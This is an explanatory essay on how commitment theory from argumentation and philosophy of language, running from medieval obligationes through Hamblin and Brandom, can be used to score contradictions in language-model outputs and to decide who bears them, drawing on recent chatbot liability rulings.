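# Identifying what a language model's outputs commit it to without attributing mental states

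## What a commitment is and how it differs from a belief

In the theory of argument and the philosophy of language, a commitment is a claim that others can hold someone to because of what they have said or written, whether or not anyone believes it. Philosophers and logicians developed the idea for debates between people. It can also help readers work out what a language model's output implies and where it contradicts itself, without settling what the model thinks, if it thinks anything.

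Suppose a user asks a cooking chatbot for a dinner without nuts. The reply is a recipe for pasta in a creamy sauce, and it includes the sentence "This dish contains no nuts." A few questions later, the user asks what makes the sauce creamy, and the chatbot replies, "Ground cashews." Cashews are nuts, so both answers can't be true of the same dish. We can see this without a theory of the chatbot's mind. The program may have no beliefs about the dish, or some internal trace of the cashews may have been there from the start. In either case, the answers contradict each other and endanger a guest with a nut allergy.

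A claim is what a sentence puts forward as true, such as that a dish contains no nuts. A speaker who makes a claim is committed to it, which means that others may object if the speaker later contradicts it, and may ask for reasons. A speaker is entitled to a commitment when they have adequate grounds for it. A cook who guesses that the dish contains no nuts and says so is just as committed to the claim as one who has read the whole ingredient list, but isn't entitled to it. Belief and intention describe the agent, not the record of what the agent has said. To believe something is to take it to be true in a way that shapes what one does, and to intend something is to have a settled plan to do it. People hold many beliefs they never voice, and they can be committed to claims they don't believe, as a liar is.

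A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, score a whole continuation y after a text x by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

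Two contradictory continuations, such as "yes" and "no", can both have a sizeable probability at the same moment, but only the one that the software prints goes on record. The chatbot's earlier answers are part of x, so they influence what comes next, but the basic procedure has no separate step that compares a new sentence with the old ones and blocks it if they contradict each other. A scorekeeper, the person or program that records commitments and judges what follows from them, has to make that comparison. Some machine-learning papers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, use "commit" in a different sense, for the moment when a model's answer becomes fixed internally, before it appears in the text.

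### The medieval game of obligationes

Universities of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had a form of debate that separated commitment from belief almost completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes it as a highly stylised exercise between an opponent and a respondent, which undergraduates studied as part of logic. The "obligations" in the name are logical, and the ordinary duty to accept what one believes to be true has only a marginal place in the exercise.

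In the best-studied variety, positio, the opponent begins by positing a statement, the positum, which is usually false. If the respondent admits it, the opponent proposes further statements one at a time, and the respondent must answer each with "I concede it", "I deny it" or "I doubt it". Walter Burley's version of the rules was more or less the standard one. Let K stand for the positum, together with everything the respondent has conceded so far and the negation of everything the respondent has denied. Then:

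- if K logically implies the proposed statement, the respondent must concede it;
- if K logically implies its negation, the respondent must deny it;
- if K implies neither, the statement counts as irrelevant, and the respondent answers from knowledge of the actual facts, doubting whatever he does not know.

The encyclopedia's example starts from the positum that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. The opponent first proposes that Atlanta lies south of the Mason-Dixon Line. Nothing in K settles this, and it is true, so the respondent concedes it. When the opponent then proposes that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line, the respondent must concede that too, because it now follows. If the opponent makes the same proposals in reverse order, the respondent must deny both. The capital of Pennsylvania does not in fact lie south of the line, and once the respondent has denied that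 it does, it follows from the positum that Atlanta does not either.

Burley's rules never force a respondent to concede an inconsistent set of statements, but they can force him to give different answers to the same statement. Suppose the positum is "p or q", and the respondent knows that q is false but doesn't know whether p is true. Asked about p, he doubts it. Asked about q, he denies it. Asked about p again, he must concede it, because it follows from the positum and his denial of q. He has learned nothing about p in the meantime; his answer changes because his denial of q is now on the record.

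Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, removed this oddity by testing each proposed statement against the positum alone. The order of questions then stops mattering and the respondent has much less to remember, but his answers can contradict one another. For example, someone sitting in Oxford who has admitted the positum "you are in Rome or you are running" must concede that statement, but also that he is not in Rome and that he is not running. Anyone checking a long conversation today has the same choice. They can compare each new answer with everything said so far, and accept that the verdict depends on the order of the questions, or compare it only with a fixed starting text, and let some contradictions through.

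This sort of consistency also doesn't show that the respondent's concessions are true. Under Burley's rules, once the respondent has admitted a known falsehood, the opponent can make them concede almost anything. Suppose the positum is that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the opponent proposes "Either Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania or Philadelphia is in Texas." The positum neither implies this sentence nor rules it out, so the respondent must concede it because its first half is true. Together with the positum, it implies that Philadelphia is in Texas, which the respondent must concede next. Scholars have used this manoeuvre as an objection to reading positio as a theory of what would happen if the positum were true. Others read positio as an exercise in staying consistent or an ancestor of the thesis defence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,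 no one has yet explained the genre in a fully satisfactory way.

In the game, unlike in ordinary talk, it was always clear when a commitment held and who was its bearer (the party to whom it is assigned). The respondent's obligations began when he admitted the positum and ended when the opponent called time.

### Hamblin's commitment stores

The modern notion of commitment comes from Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher and computing pioneer (Walton and Johnson 2011, *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*). In *Fallacies* (1970), Hamblin needed an account of what makes an argument good. He based it on whether the parties accept the premises, rather than on whether the premises are known to be true or somebody believes them. According to *A dialogue model of belief*, he saw difficulties in formalising rational argument with operators for knowledge and belief, and he thought "believed" was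 too psychological a word because it suggests mental states. On his account, the parties must accept the premises and the kind of step that leads from them to the conclusion. Any unstated premises must be of a kind the parties accept can be left out, and the conclusion must be something they would not have accepted without the argument.

Acceptance in this sense leaves a public record, which Hamblin called a commitment store. Each player in a dialogue has one, and it holds a running tally of statements. Asserting a statement adds it to the store, retracting it removes it, and rules fix the effect of every other kind of move. Hamblin wrote that a player's store "need not correspond with his real beliefs", though he expected it to work roughly as if it did.

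Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe took this further in a 1995 study that distinguished several types of dialogue, including persuasion and information seeking. Under the definition that comes from Hamblin and from them, a person's commitments are the statements the person has gone on record as accepting, through words or, for commitments to act, through deeds. *A dialogue model of belief* warns that builders of software agents also use "commitment" to mean an agent's persistent intention to do something or a promise to someone else. For claims, the relevant sense is an obligation to support a statement when another party challenges it.

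Software researchers ran into the problem of unknowable beliefs well before chatbots were common. Their main alternative to commitments was the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives and forms intentions from its beliefs and desires. A typical communication rule in this model allows agent A to tell agent B something only if A believes it and can establish that B does not. Such a rule is hard to implement because the programmer may have no way of determining what A believes, let alone what A believes about B. Singh in 1998, and many others in the field, moved to commitments for this reason. A program can also use both. Parsons and Sklar, in *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*, describe agents that have both a set of beliefs and a store of what they have uttered. Researchers in that line of work usually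 assumed that the beliefs stay fixed during a dialogue while the store changes, so an agent could concede a point and go on acting as before.

People can also commit themselves to claims that conflict with their beliefs. One example in the literature is an amateur investor who believes, deep down, that only the stockbroker ever wins, yet accepts the broker's forecast of enormous gains. Another way to distinguish commitment from belief is to compare two sentences. "It is raining, but I do not believe it is raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true at once. "It is raining, but I am not committed to its raining" has a different problem, because anyone who sincerely says it takes on, with the first three words, the commitment that the rest denies.

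Commitments remain evidence about beliefs. *A dialogue model of belief* treats a belief as a hypothesis that best explains what an agent has said and done. The believed proposition is one that the agent does not easily give up, holds more or less strongly, acts on and defends when challenged. The method weighs eight kinds of evidence for such a hypothesis and four kinds against it. On this account, the belief is inferred from the agent's commitments, and later evidence can overturn the inference. Such inferences are routine for people but contested for language models. One response is David Chalmers's weaker notion of quasi-belief, which requires only that a system can be interpreted, from its behaviour, as believing something.

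### Brandom's scorekeeping

A store in Hamblin's style records what the players have accepted, but we also need an account of what accepting each entry involves. Robert Brandom supplied one in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment and licenses others to undertake it too. He describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons in which every player keeps score on every other. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest score as a list of the claims a player is committed to, with a star beside those the player is also entitled to.

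Brandom's three relations between claims determine how the score changes. An inference from p to q preserves commitment if commitment to p counts as commitment to q. Labinaz (2018), in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, gives the example that anyone committed to the claim that Milan is east of Turin is also committed to the claim that Turin is west of Milan. An inference preserves entitlement if entitlement to p counts as entitlement to q unless there is a reason against it. Someone entitled to claim that a match is dry and well made is entitled to claim that it will light when struck, though such matches occasionally fail. Finally, p is incompatible with q if commitment to p precludes entitlement to q, as "the red pen is on the wooden table in the kitchen" precludes entitlement to "there is no wooden table in the kitchen". The inference about Milan and Turin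 is good because of what "east" and "west" mean, not because of its logical form. Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, calls such inferences material inferences, and the inference from cashews to nuts is one of them.

In the pasta conversation, a scorekeeper lists the no-nuts answer along with its consequences: no almonds, no walnuts, no cashews. The scorekeeper also stars the claim, because in Brandom's game a speaker is entitled to an assertion by default until somebody challenges it. When "Ground cashews" appears, the scorekeeper lists it and its consequence, that the dish contains nuts. The two claims are incompatible, so the scorekeeper removes both stars but keeps both claims on the list. Under Burley's rules, a respondent's record becomes contradictory only if he makes a mistake, and Hamblin's speaker must check each new statement against the store before making it. Brandom's score,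 however, allows for a speaker who has already contradicted himself, which is the case an evaluator of chatbots most needs to record.

A challenge cancels the default entitlement to a claim, but the speaker can regain it by giving grounds or by deferring to someone who has them. Retracting a claim also removes whatever followed from it, and may free other claims that it was blocking. If the cashew answer was wrong and ricotta made the sauce creamy, withdrawing that answer would allow the no-nuts claim to have its star back.

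A scorekeeper uses these relations to update the list, but MacFarlane argues that they are not rules of reasoning that instruct anyone who holds p to conclude q. They leave open how the speaker should respond, because if p commits a speaker to q and q is plainly false, it may be more sensible to give up p, a point he takes from Gilbert Harman. MacFarlane adds that the score does not record how a speaker arrived at a claim. Being committed without entitlement counts against a player, however it came about. Suppose somebody challenges Tom's statement that an apple is ripe, and Tom replies that it is a Winesap and it is red. A scorekeeper who regards that as good support will restore Tom's entitlement, even if Tom never drew the connection.

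MacFarlane means this as a criticism, since Brandom had presented inferring as the act that ties meaning to use. For judging a language model, though, it is almost an advantage. Researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer, and an evaluator can keep this kind of score without settling that question. But the score depends on who keeps it. David Lewis, from whom Brandom borrowed the scorekeeping comparison, gave each conversation a single scoreboard, as in baseball, whereas Brandom gives every participant their own, which they fill in according to their own view of what follows from what. In the pasta conversation, a botanist who insists that cashews are seeds may find no contradiction where an allergist finds a dangerous one. Two evaluators with the same transcript can therefore disagree, and any published count of a model's contradictions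 depends on someone's judgment about which claims are incompatible.

Labinaz raises a different objection. Much of what people say falls short of flat assertion, and he argues that Brandom's model lacks the resources to distinguish between newspaper sentences that open with "Perhaps", "Well, I guess" or "I firmly believe". The objection also applies to chatbots, whose answers often include hedges. A scorekeeper can partly answer it by including the hedge in the claim, so that "this dish probably contains no nuts" is listed as a claim about what is probable. The three relations then still work. But Labinaz is concerned with differences in force, meaning what a speaker does with a sentence. Someone who offers a guess has less of an obligation to defend it when challenged than someone who makes an assertion, and a list of claims with stars doesn't record that difference.

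The central terms are disputed. Brandom presents commitment and entitlement as analogous to obligation and permission. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) argues that the analogy cannot be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative concept at all. The pasta conversation shows one difficulty with the analogy. Whatever is obligatory is usually understood to be permitted as well, but a speaker can easily be committed to a claim without being entitled to it.

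### When the speaker is a program

Brandom's scorekeepers are people who hold one another responsible. Each keeps score on the others and is scored by them, gives and demands reasons, and stands to lose something by making claims without grounds. It is an open question how much of this account applies when one of the speakers is a program. When challenged, a chatbot will produce more text, which often reads like a good reason. Its users can stop relying on it, and the company that runs it can alter it or switch it off. It is far from obvious that any of this amounts to holding the program responsible, and philosophers disagree even about whether a chatbot can assert anything.

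The scorekeeper, at least, need not be a player. A jury weighs a witness's answers against each other without taking part in the questioning. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) builds a method on this model, treating talk between opponents as the management of public commitments in front of an audience that judges. It uses 3,325 pairs of question and answer from cross-examinations in three American trials, those of the West Memphis Three, O. J. Simpson and the Enron executives. In one of its illustrations, a flight attendant accused of falsifying an incident report replies that a colleague once corrected one. The reply suggests a denial while putting very little on record. It helps the witness for the moment, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated it as harmful. Across the models tested, larger ones came closer to human judgments, and those with added reasoning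 ability often did worse. Judging who gains from an answer is harder than seeing that cashews are nuts, so the result is a reason for caution about using programs as scorekeepers more than an argument against it.

The commitment-preserving relation is the easiest of Brandom's three to apply to a program, because it needs only sentences and someone who knows what follows from them. Entitlement is harder to apply. Speakers get it by default because we presume they could back up their claims if asked, and nobody has to presume this of a chatbot. A cautious scorekeeper could withhold entitlement until somebody has checked the recipe.

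This causes trouble for incompatibility as well, since Brandom defines it through entitlement. The simplest remedy is to call two claims incompatible when they cannot both be true. That would be a concession for Brandom, who wanted to explain meaning without starting from truth. An evaluator has no such aim, and MacFarlane argues that Brandom's starting point, explaining meaning through use, fits a theory built on truth just as well. The finding about the pasta conversation then becomes a conditional claim that if someone stands behind the no-nuts answer, they cannot also stand behind the cashew answer. It does not settle whether the program, the company that offers it or the cook who relied on it owes the allergic guest an explanation.

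## Who is bound by what a model says

A commitment record needs a bearer, the person or thing whose commitments it lists. The scorekeeper's choice of bearer hardly mattered in the pasta conversation, because one user got both answers in one chat, but it does matter when the scorekeeper compares answers from different chats.

Suppose a supermarket puts a chatbot on its website, using a model rented from a developer. An instruction at the start of every chat tells the model to answer as Max, a shop assistant. Anna asks whether the shop's own green pesto contains nuts, and Max replies that it doesn't. Later, in a separate chat, Ben asks the same question, and Max replies that it contains cashews. Meanwhile, Anna has told a dinner guest that the pesto is nut-free. The scorekeeper could assign these claims to any of five bearers.

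| Bearer | What goes on its record | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights (the file of numbers that training produces) | Both answers, plus everything the same weights produce for the developer's other customers | Yes |
| One conversation | One answer for each chat | No |
| The character, Max | Both answers, if Max is the same character in both chats | Yes |
| The company, here the supermarket | Both answers, plus the label on the jar and the rest of the website | Yes |
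| The user who repeats the output, here Anna | "No nuts" | No |

One of the two answers is false, and Anna's guest is in the same danger, whichever bearer the scorekeeper picks. The choice affects only whether the scorekeeper can find a fault by comparing the answers, without looking at the jar.

The weights are a poor choice of party to bind, even though people talk about what "the model" said. The same weights also write villains' lines, advertising copy and both sides of school debates. Even with those outputs left out, a record of what the weights had said would contain contradictions. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers in two fresh chats. Over millions of chats, this would produce contradictions on almost any question where the model's probabilities are split. An evaluator would learn very little from one more contradiction,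 and more from how often each answer comes up.

If the weights are the party bound by an output, what a user would regard as one speaker can also count as two. Some services switch between a standard model and a slower reasoning model within a single chat. If the standard model produced "no nuts" and the reasoning model later produced "cashews", each set of weights would be committed to only one answer, so there would be no contradiction, even though the user read both answers in the same chat.

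### What a user is talking to

Philosophers of mind have faced a similar choice when asking where a language model's mind would be if it had one. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to quasi-agents, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He takes these quasi-agents to be virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware.

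*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews Chalmers's candidates for the interlocutor in a conversation with a language model. A model is an abstract object, which need not be running anywhere. A physical instance is the model running on particular machines. Chalmers wants an interlocutor that persists through a conversation, but several physical instances may contribute to a single chat at different stages. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines run it. It persists when the machines change, but a chat that switches between two models would contain two virtual instances. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, which remains the same individual even when the service changes models halfway through, although that individual is then spread across different machines and models. *Where is the Mind?* defends the virtual instance instead, and accepts that a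 change of model brings in a second mind.

Chalmers makes the idea of a scattered individual less strange by comparing it to an online shopping cart, as *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports. The cart runs on several machines around the world, yet the customer sees one cart and can put things in it. Virtual entities of this kind are as real as everyday objects, but in a different way. The comparison fits a commitment record even better than it fits a mind, because the scorekeeper adds and removes claims and has no reason to ask which server produced them.

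Minds and records needn't have the same boundaries, so a scorekeeper can assign commitments to the whole thread without agreeing with Chalmers about minds. Even if *Where is the Mind?* is right and a chat with two models contains two minds, the user still has one transcript and can reasonably complain when its second half contradicts its first.

The character has one advantage over the thread because it can appear in many chats, but this also makes it harder to identify. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the character that seems to persist through a conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion", which *Where is the Mind?* disputes. Even if the character is not an illusion, we need a way to tell whether Max in Anna's chat is the same character as Max in Ben's. A shared name and opening instruction may not settle this, since Ben could ask Max to talk like a pirate or pretend to work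 for a rival shop. In a commercial setting, the company chooses the name and writes the instruction, so a record for the character will often be part of the company's record under another heading.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

A scorekeeper can record commitments for a thread or a character, but that doesn't show that either can take them on. People usually take on commitments by asserting things, so much of the debate about what can bear commitments has been about whether chatbots can assert.

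Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current language models can't. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, roughly the function of being true or informative.
2. It can assert only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.
3. The outputs of a model that has had no training beyond predicting text lack a descriptive function.
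4. The outputs of a model that developers have fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may have one.
5. Nobody can sanction even the fine-tuned models.
6. So neither kind of model can assert.

Most of the disagreement is over step 5. According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), a sanction on this account requires that hearers track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn grant that people can track how reliable a chatbot is, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape a model's behaviour during fine-tuning. But they see no sense in which a bad rating is bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests of its own. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings,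 to have interests.

They use an imaginary thermometer to argue that only something with interests can assert. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its reliability and it responds to them, yet it seems absurd to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. Williams and Bayne share this intuition, but they explain it by pointing out that the thermometer can't defend or explain a reading, doesn't switch between reporting and pretending, and doesn't understand what its output means. If an engineer added all of these abilities, they argue, it would be less obvious that the device fell far short of asserting. The example therefore doesn't show that the thermometer fails to assert because it lacks interests.

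One argument that chatbots make assertions starts with their function, since people use them largely because their answers are informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to do different things with sentences. People don't object to a false sentence in a short story, but researchers complain about made-up answers, which assumes that some outputs present things as facts and others don't. Advanced chatbots also behave much as asserters do. When challenged, they usually defend a claim or give reasons for it, they mostly avoid contradicting it right afterward, and they tend to withdraw it when someone shows that it has no support.

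On the other side, Williams and Bayne set out four objections:

- Asserting requires understanding, and a system that has learned from text alone may grasp only relations between words.
- Asserting requires the capacity for belief and intention. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that a machine's "assertions" belong in scare quotes, because the concept involves deciding to say something that may or may not mirror what one believes.
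- On Paul Grice's account, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and intend the recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for believing. That takes an ability to reason about other minds, and in studies up to 2024 the models' ability to do so was fragile.
- Asserting requires standing in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Butlin and Viebahn's argument is one version of this objection.

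Williams and Bayne reply that each requirement can be met in part. For belief, they cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether an input sentence was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. For intention, Williams and Bayne cite Todd and colleagues, who found compact internal states that represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and who could start or interrupt the task by altering those states. Neither result amounts to a full belief or intention, and Williams and Bayne don't claim otherwise.

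They conclude that chatbots are proto-asserters, and compare them to toddlers. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!" She may not fully understand the word, has a limited grasp of what her listener knows, and doesn't worry about her reputation for honesty. She hasn't quite asserted that she went to the zoo, but she has done more than make a noise. Green and Michel had objected to this sort of view in 2022, arguing that promising, asserting and betting don't come in degrees.

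The graded view seems to explain how children learn to speak much better than the other view does. It is less useful to a scorekeeper, who must either record "no nuts" as a commitment or leave it off. But the scorekeeper can still use Williams and Bayne's list of abilities. An evaluator can separately test whether a chatbot defends its claims, explains them and retracts them under pressure.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds that chatbots can't assert anything. He treats assertion as one way of passing on knowledge, in which speakers give their word. Asserting requires the ability to cooperate, which in turn requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. This respect calls for respect in return, so if language models had it, we would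 owe it to them. He holds that we don't owe them this respect, and infers that they lack it and so can't be cooperative speakers or make assertions.

A common reply to this argument, which Freiman and Miller illustrate with an airport loudspeaker, is that if an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it should also be one when a computer produces the same words and travellers learn the same thing from them. Almotahari answers that if this "quasi-assertion" depends on cooperation, models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge differently from human speech.

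Chatbots may fit his definition of respect, however, because developers train them to serve the user's purpose in a conversation, which looks much like the disposition he describes. He could reply that the model doesn't deliberate, but then his argument would depend on what happens inside the model and depend little on the premise about what we owe it. He also allows that other people may use "assertion" for a wider range of declarative speech, which would include the claims on a commitment record.

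### Speaking for somebody else

If a chatbot can't assert, perhaps somebody asserts through it. Philip Nickel suggested this for machines in 2013, and compared it to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The father makes the request through her and is responsible for it. Nickel argued that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. On this view, the supermarket told Anna, through Max, that the pesto contains no nuts.

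Williams and Bayne object that it is often unclear who the principal is, the person for whom the proxy speaks. In Green and Michel's example, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind every fine the system issues, so the department is clearly the principal. But when somebody asks a general-purpose chatbot about the causes of the First World War, no person writes or approves the answer.

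Williams and Bayne take a further difficulty from Butlin and Viebahn, which is that a proxy can be either a channel or an interpreter. Somebody who reads out another person's script is only a channel. If a chatbot is a proxy in this sense, it is no different from a talking clock, and the account omits everything that made it look like a speaker. A spokesperson with freedom to interpret makes their own assertions about what the principal thinks, and people can hold the spokesperson accountable for getting it wrong. But this requires all the abilities that the proxy account was supposed to do without. Williams and Bayne find a similar lack of contrast in Fintan Mallory's fictionalism, on which users play a game of make-believe with the chatbot as a prop. They object that, on this view, the only real difference between a chatbot and a calculator is that the chatbot is a better prop.

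Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxies fail because commitments in speech are directed from one speaker to one hearer. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when people look for someone to hold responsible and find no suitable candidate, as some think happened after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Löhr thinks chatbots open a special kind of gap. A drunk driver answers to the whole community, but someone who tells you that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to you that this is true, so you can demand an explanation in a way that a stranger can't.

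Löhr's argument then depends on cases in which the chatbot's apparent obligations differ from the company's. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa, sold with a clear warning that it will need about a year to learn its owner's habits. When the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, and Löhr accepts that Alexa is only a proxy. In a second case, the owner tells Alexa to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, because the device works as advertised and is still learning. Löhr says Amazon would be responsible for a defective product, but this one isn't defective, and the engineers neither controlled the mistake nor could have predicted it. If neither Alexa nor Amazon owes the owner anything, nobody is responsible for Alexa's words. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to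 some chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that they don't speak and that we have no vocabulary for what they do.

Even for someone who rejects the rest, the point about direction means that each entry in a commitment record should include the hearer as well as the claim. If the pesto does contain cashews, Ben has no complaint against anyone, because he got the right answer. Anna's complaint is that her answer was false, and it would be just as strong if Ben had never asked. The contradiction between the two chats matters to someone comparing them, such as the supermarket or a regulator.

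### The case against the model as bearer

Two papers from 2026 reject Löhr's preferred solution. Both accept that people can assess a model's outputs as true or false, consistent or inconsistent, but deny that this gives the model any commitments.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) builds on Brandom's scorekeeping. People read a model's outputs, decide whether they are correct, use them as reasons and answer for the consequences, while the model does no scorekeeping. Fenoglio argues that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, with consequences that you bear. This position isn't a capability, so no benchmark could detect it. Better models therefore won't change his conclusion, and experiments in which models report on their own internal states don't bear on it. He leaves open whether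 future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that models based on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, aren't morally responsible because of how they work. He holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must have "intrinsic intentionality", thoughts that are about something for the agent itself and not only for an observer, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that these models meet neither condition. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, and he thinks the same is true of language models when their output is wrong. In his view, picking a token at random from a probability distribution adds variety but isn't choosing.

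The weak point is his claim that transformers lack intrinsic intentionality, which he supports with older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that functionalists have never accepted. Part of his technical description is also out of date. He writes that training uses no sampling, which is true of the initial training on text, but reinforcement learning samples whole answers from the model and rewards the better ones. He could reply that the model still doesn't own a rewarded answer, but his description would still omit the stage of training that led Butlin and Viebahn to allow some models a descriptive function. Fenoglio's argument doesn't depend on such details of training. Its weakness is that it relies on a definition of commitment to exclude the model, and anyone who follows Hamblin in treating a commitment as an entry in a public store can reject that definition.

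If only people can bear commitments, the user who repeats an output deserves more attention. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where someone accepts responsibility for them. When Anna told her guest that the pesto was free of nuts, she committed herself in the ordinary way. If the guest asks how she knows, she can pass the question on to the supermarket, provided the supermarket accepts responsibility for Max's answers. Otherwise, she has no one to pass it to. Sparrow and Flenady also warn of the opposite error, in which people end up responsible for claims they never made.

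### What the courts have decided

Two rulings have tested the company's responsibility, and neither depended on the chatbot's mental state. One is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

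Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its representation was untrue or misleading, that it made the representation negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. None of these requirements concerns what the chatbot believed. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it was, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

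The airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument a remarkable submission. He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

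In effect, Rivers treated the chatbot's answer and the linked page as parts of a single record of what Air Canada had said, and the two contradict each other. Air Canada argued that the page should prevail because Moffatt could have read it. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't, and shouldn't have to check one against the other.

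The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, considered the technology in more detail on 12 May 2026, in a case summarised by the law firm MME (2026). A cosmetic surgery company used a chatbot to book appointments and answer questions. The chatbot described the two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and later as specialists in aesthetic medicine. They had no such qualifications, and the second title doesn't exist in Germany. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, that no human decided what any given answer would be, and that the chatbot had been given accurate material.

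The judges accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but held that this made no legal difference. The company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on what it produced. After the complaint, the company had quickly stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court took this as proof of control, treated the answers as the company's own misleading commercial acts, and ordered it to stop making the claims. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026.

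These rulings count against part of Löhr's argument. He says that a company is responsible for a defective product but not for many of the particular things its chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt*, the airline was held responsible for a particular statement and owed the duty to a particular customer, which is the kind of directed responsibility he thinks a proxy can't supply. He also relies on the engineers' lack of control, but the Hamm judges asked only whether the company could shape and correct the answers in general. His oven example is less affected, because its owner bought a device with a warning that it would make mistakes, and neither case involved anything like that.

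Law can also protect people who never took part in the conversation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court held a search engine's operator directly liable for AI-generated overviews containing untrue claims about a company (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content. The operator was therefore responsible to the company the claims were about, not only to the people who read them.

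DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their chatbots tell customers. *Moffatt* doesn't go that far, since Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. In June 2026 the firm knew of no similar decision in the United States. But California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

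Both *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment attributed the chatbot's statements to the company itself. This is stronger than holding the company liable in the way an owner is liable for a dog's bite, which a court could have done instead. It is close to the proxy account, although neither decision required anyone at the company to have meant, approved or even seen the words.

### Choosing a bearer for an evaluation

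An evaluator can stipulate at the start whose record a set of transcripts will count as, even if philosophers and appeal courts disagree about who is bound by a model's outputs. The evaluator should specify which model versions, opening instructions and dates the record covers, and whether it includes the company's website and printed material.

The choice of bearer can greatly change the number of contradictions an evaluator finds. Suppose an evaluator asks Max about the pesto in 1,000 fresh chats and gets "cashews" 970 times and "no nuts" 30 times, and the label lists cashews. Thirty answers are false whichever bearer the evaluator chooses. If each conversation is a separate bearer, there are no contradictions. If the supermarket is the bearer, there are 970 × 30 = 29,100 contradictory pairs, or one contradiction if the evaluator counts by question. Each figure is correct, but readers need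 to know the bearer and the counting method to interpret it.

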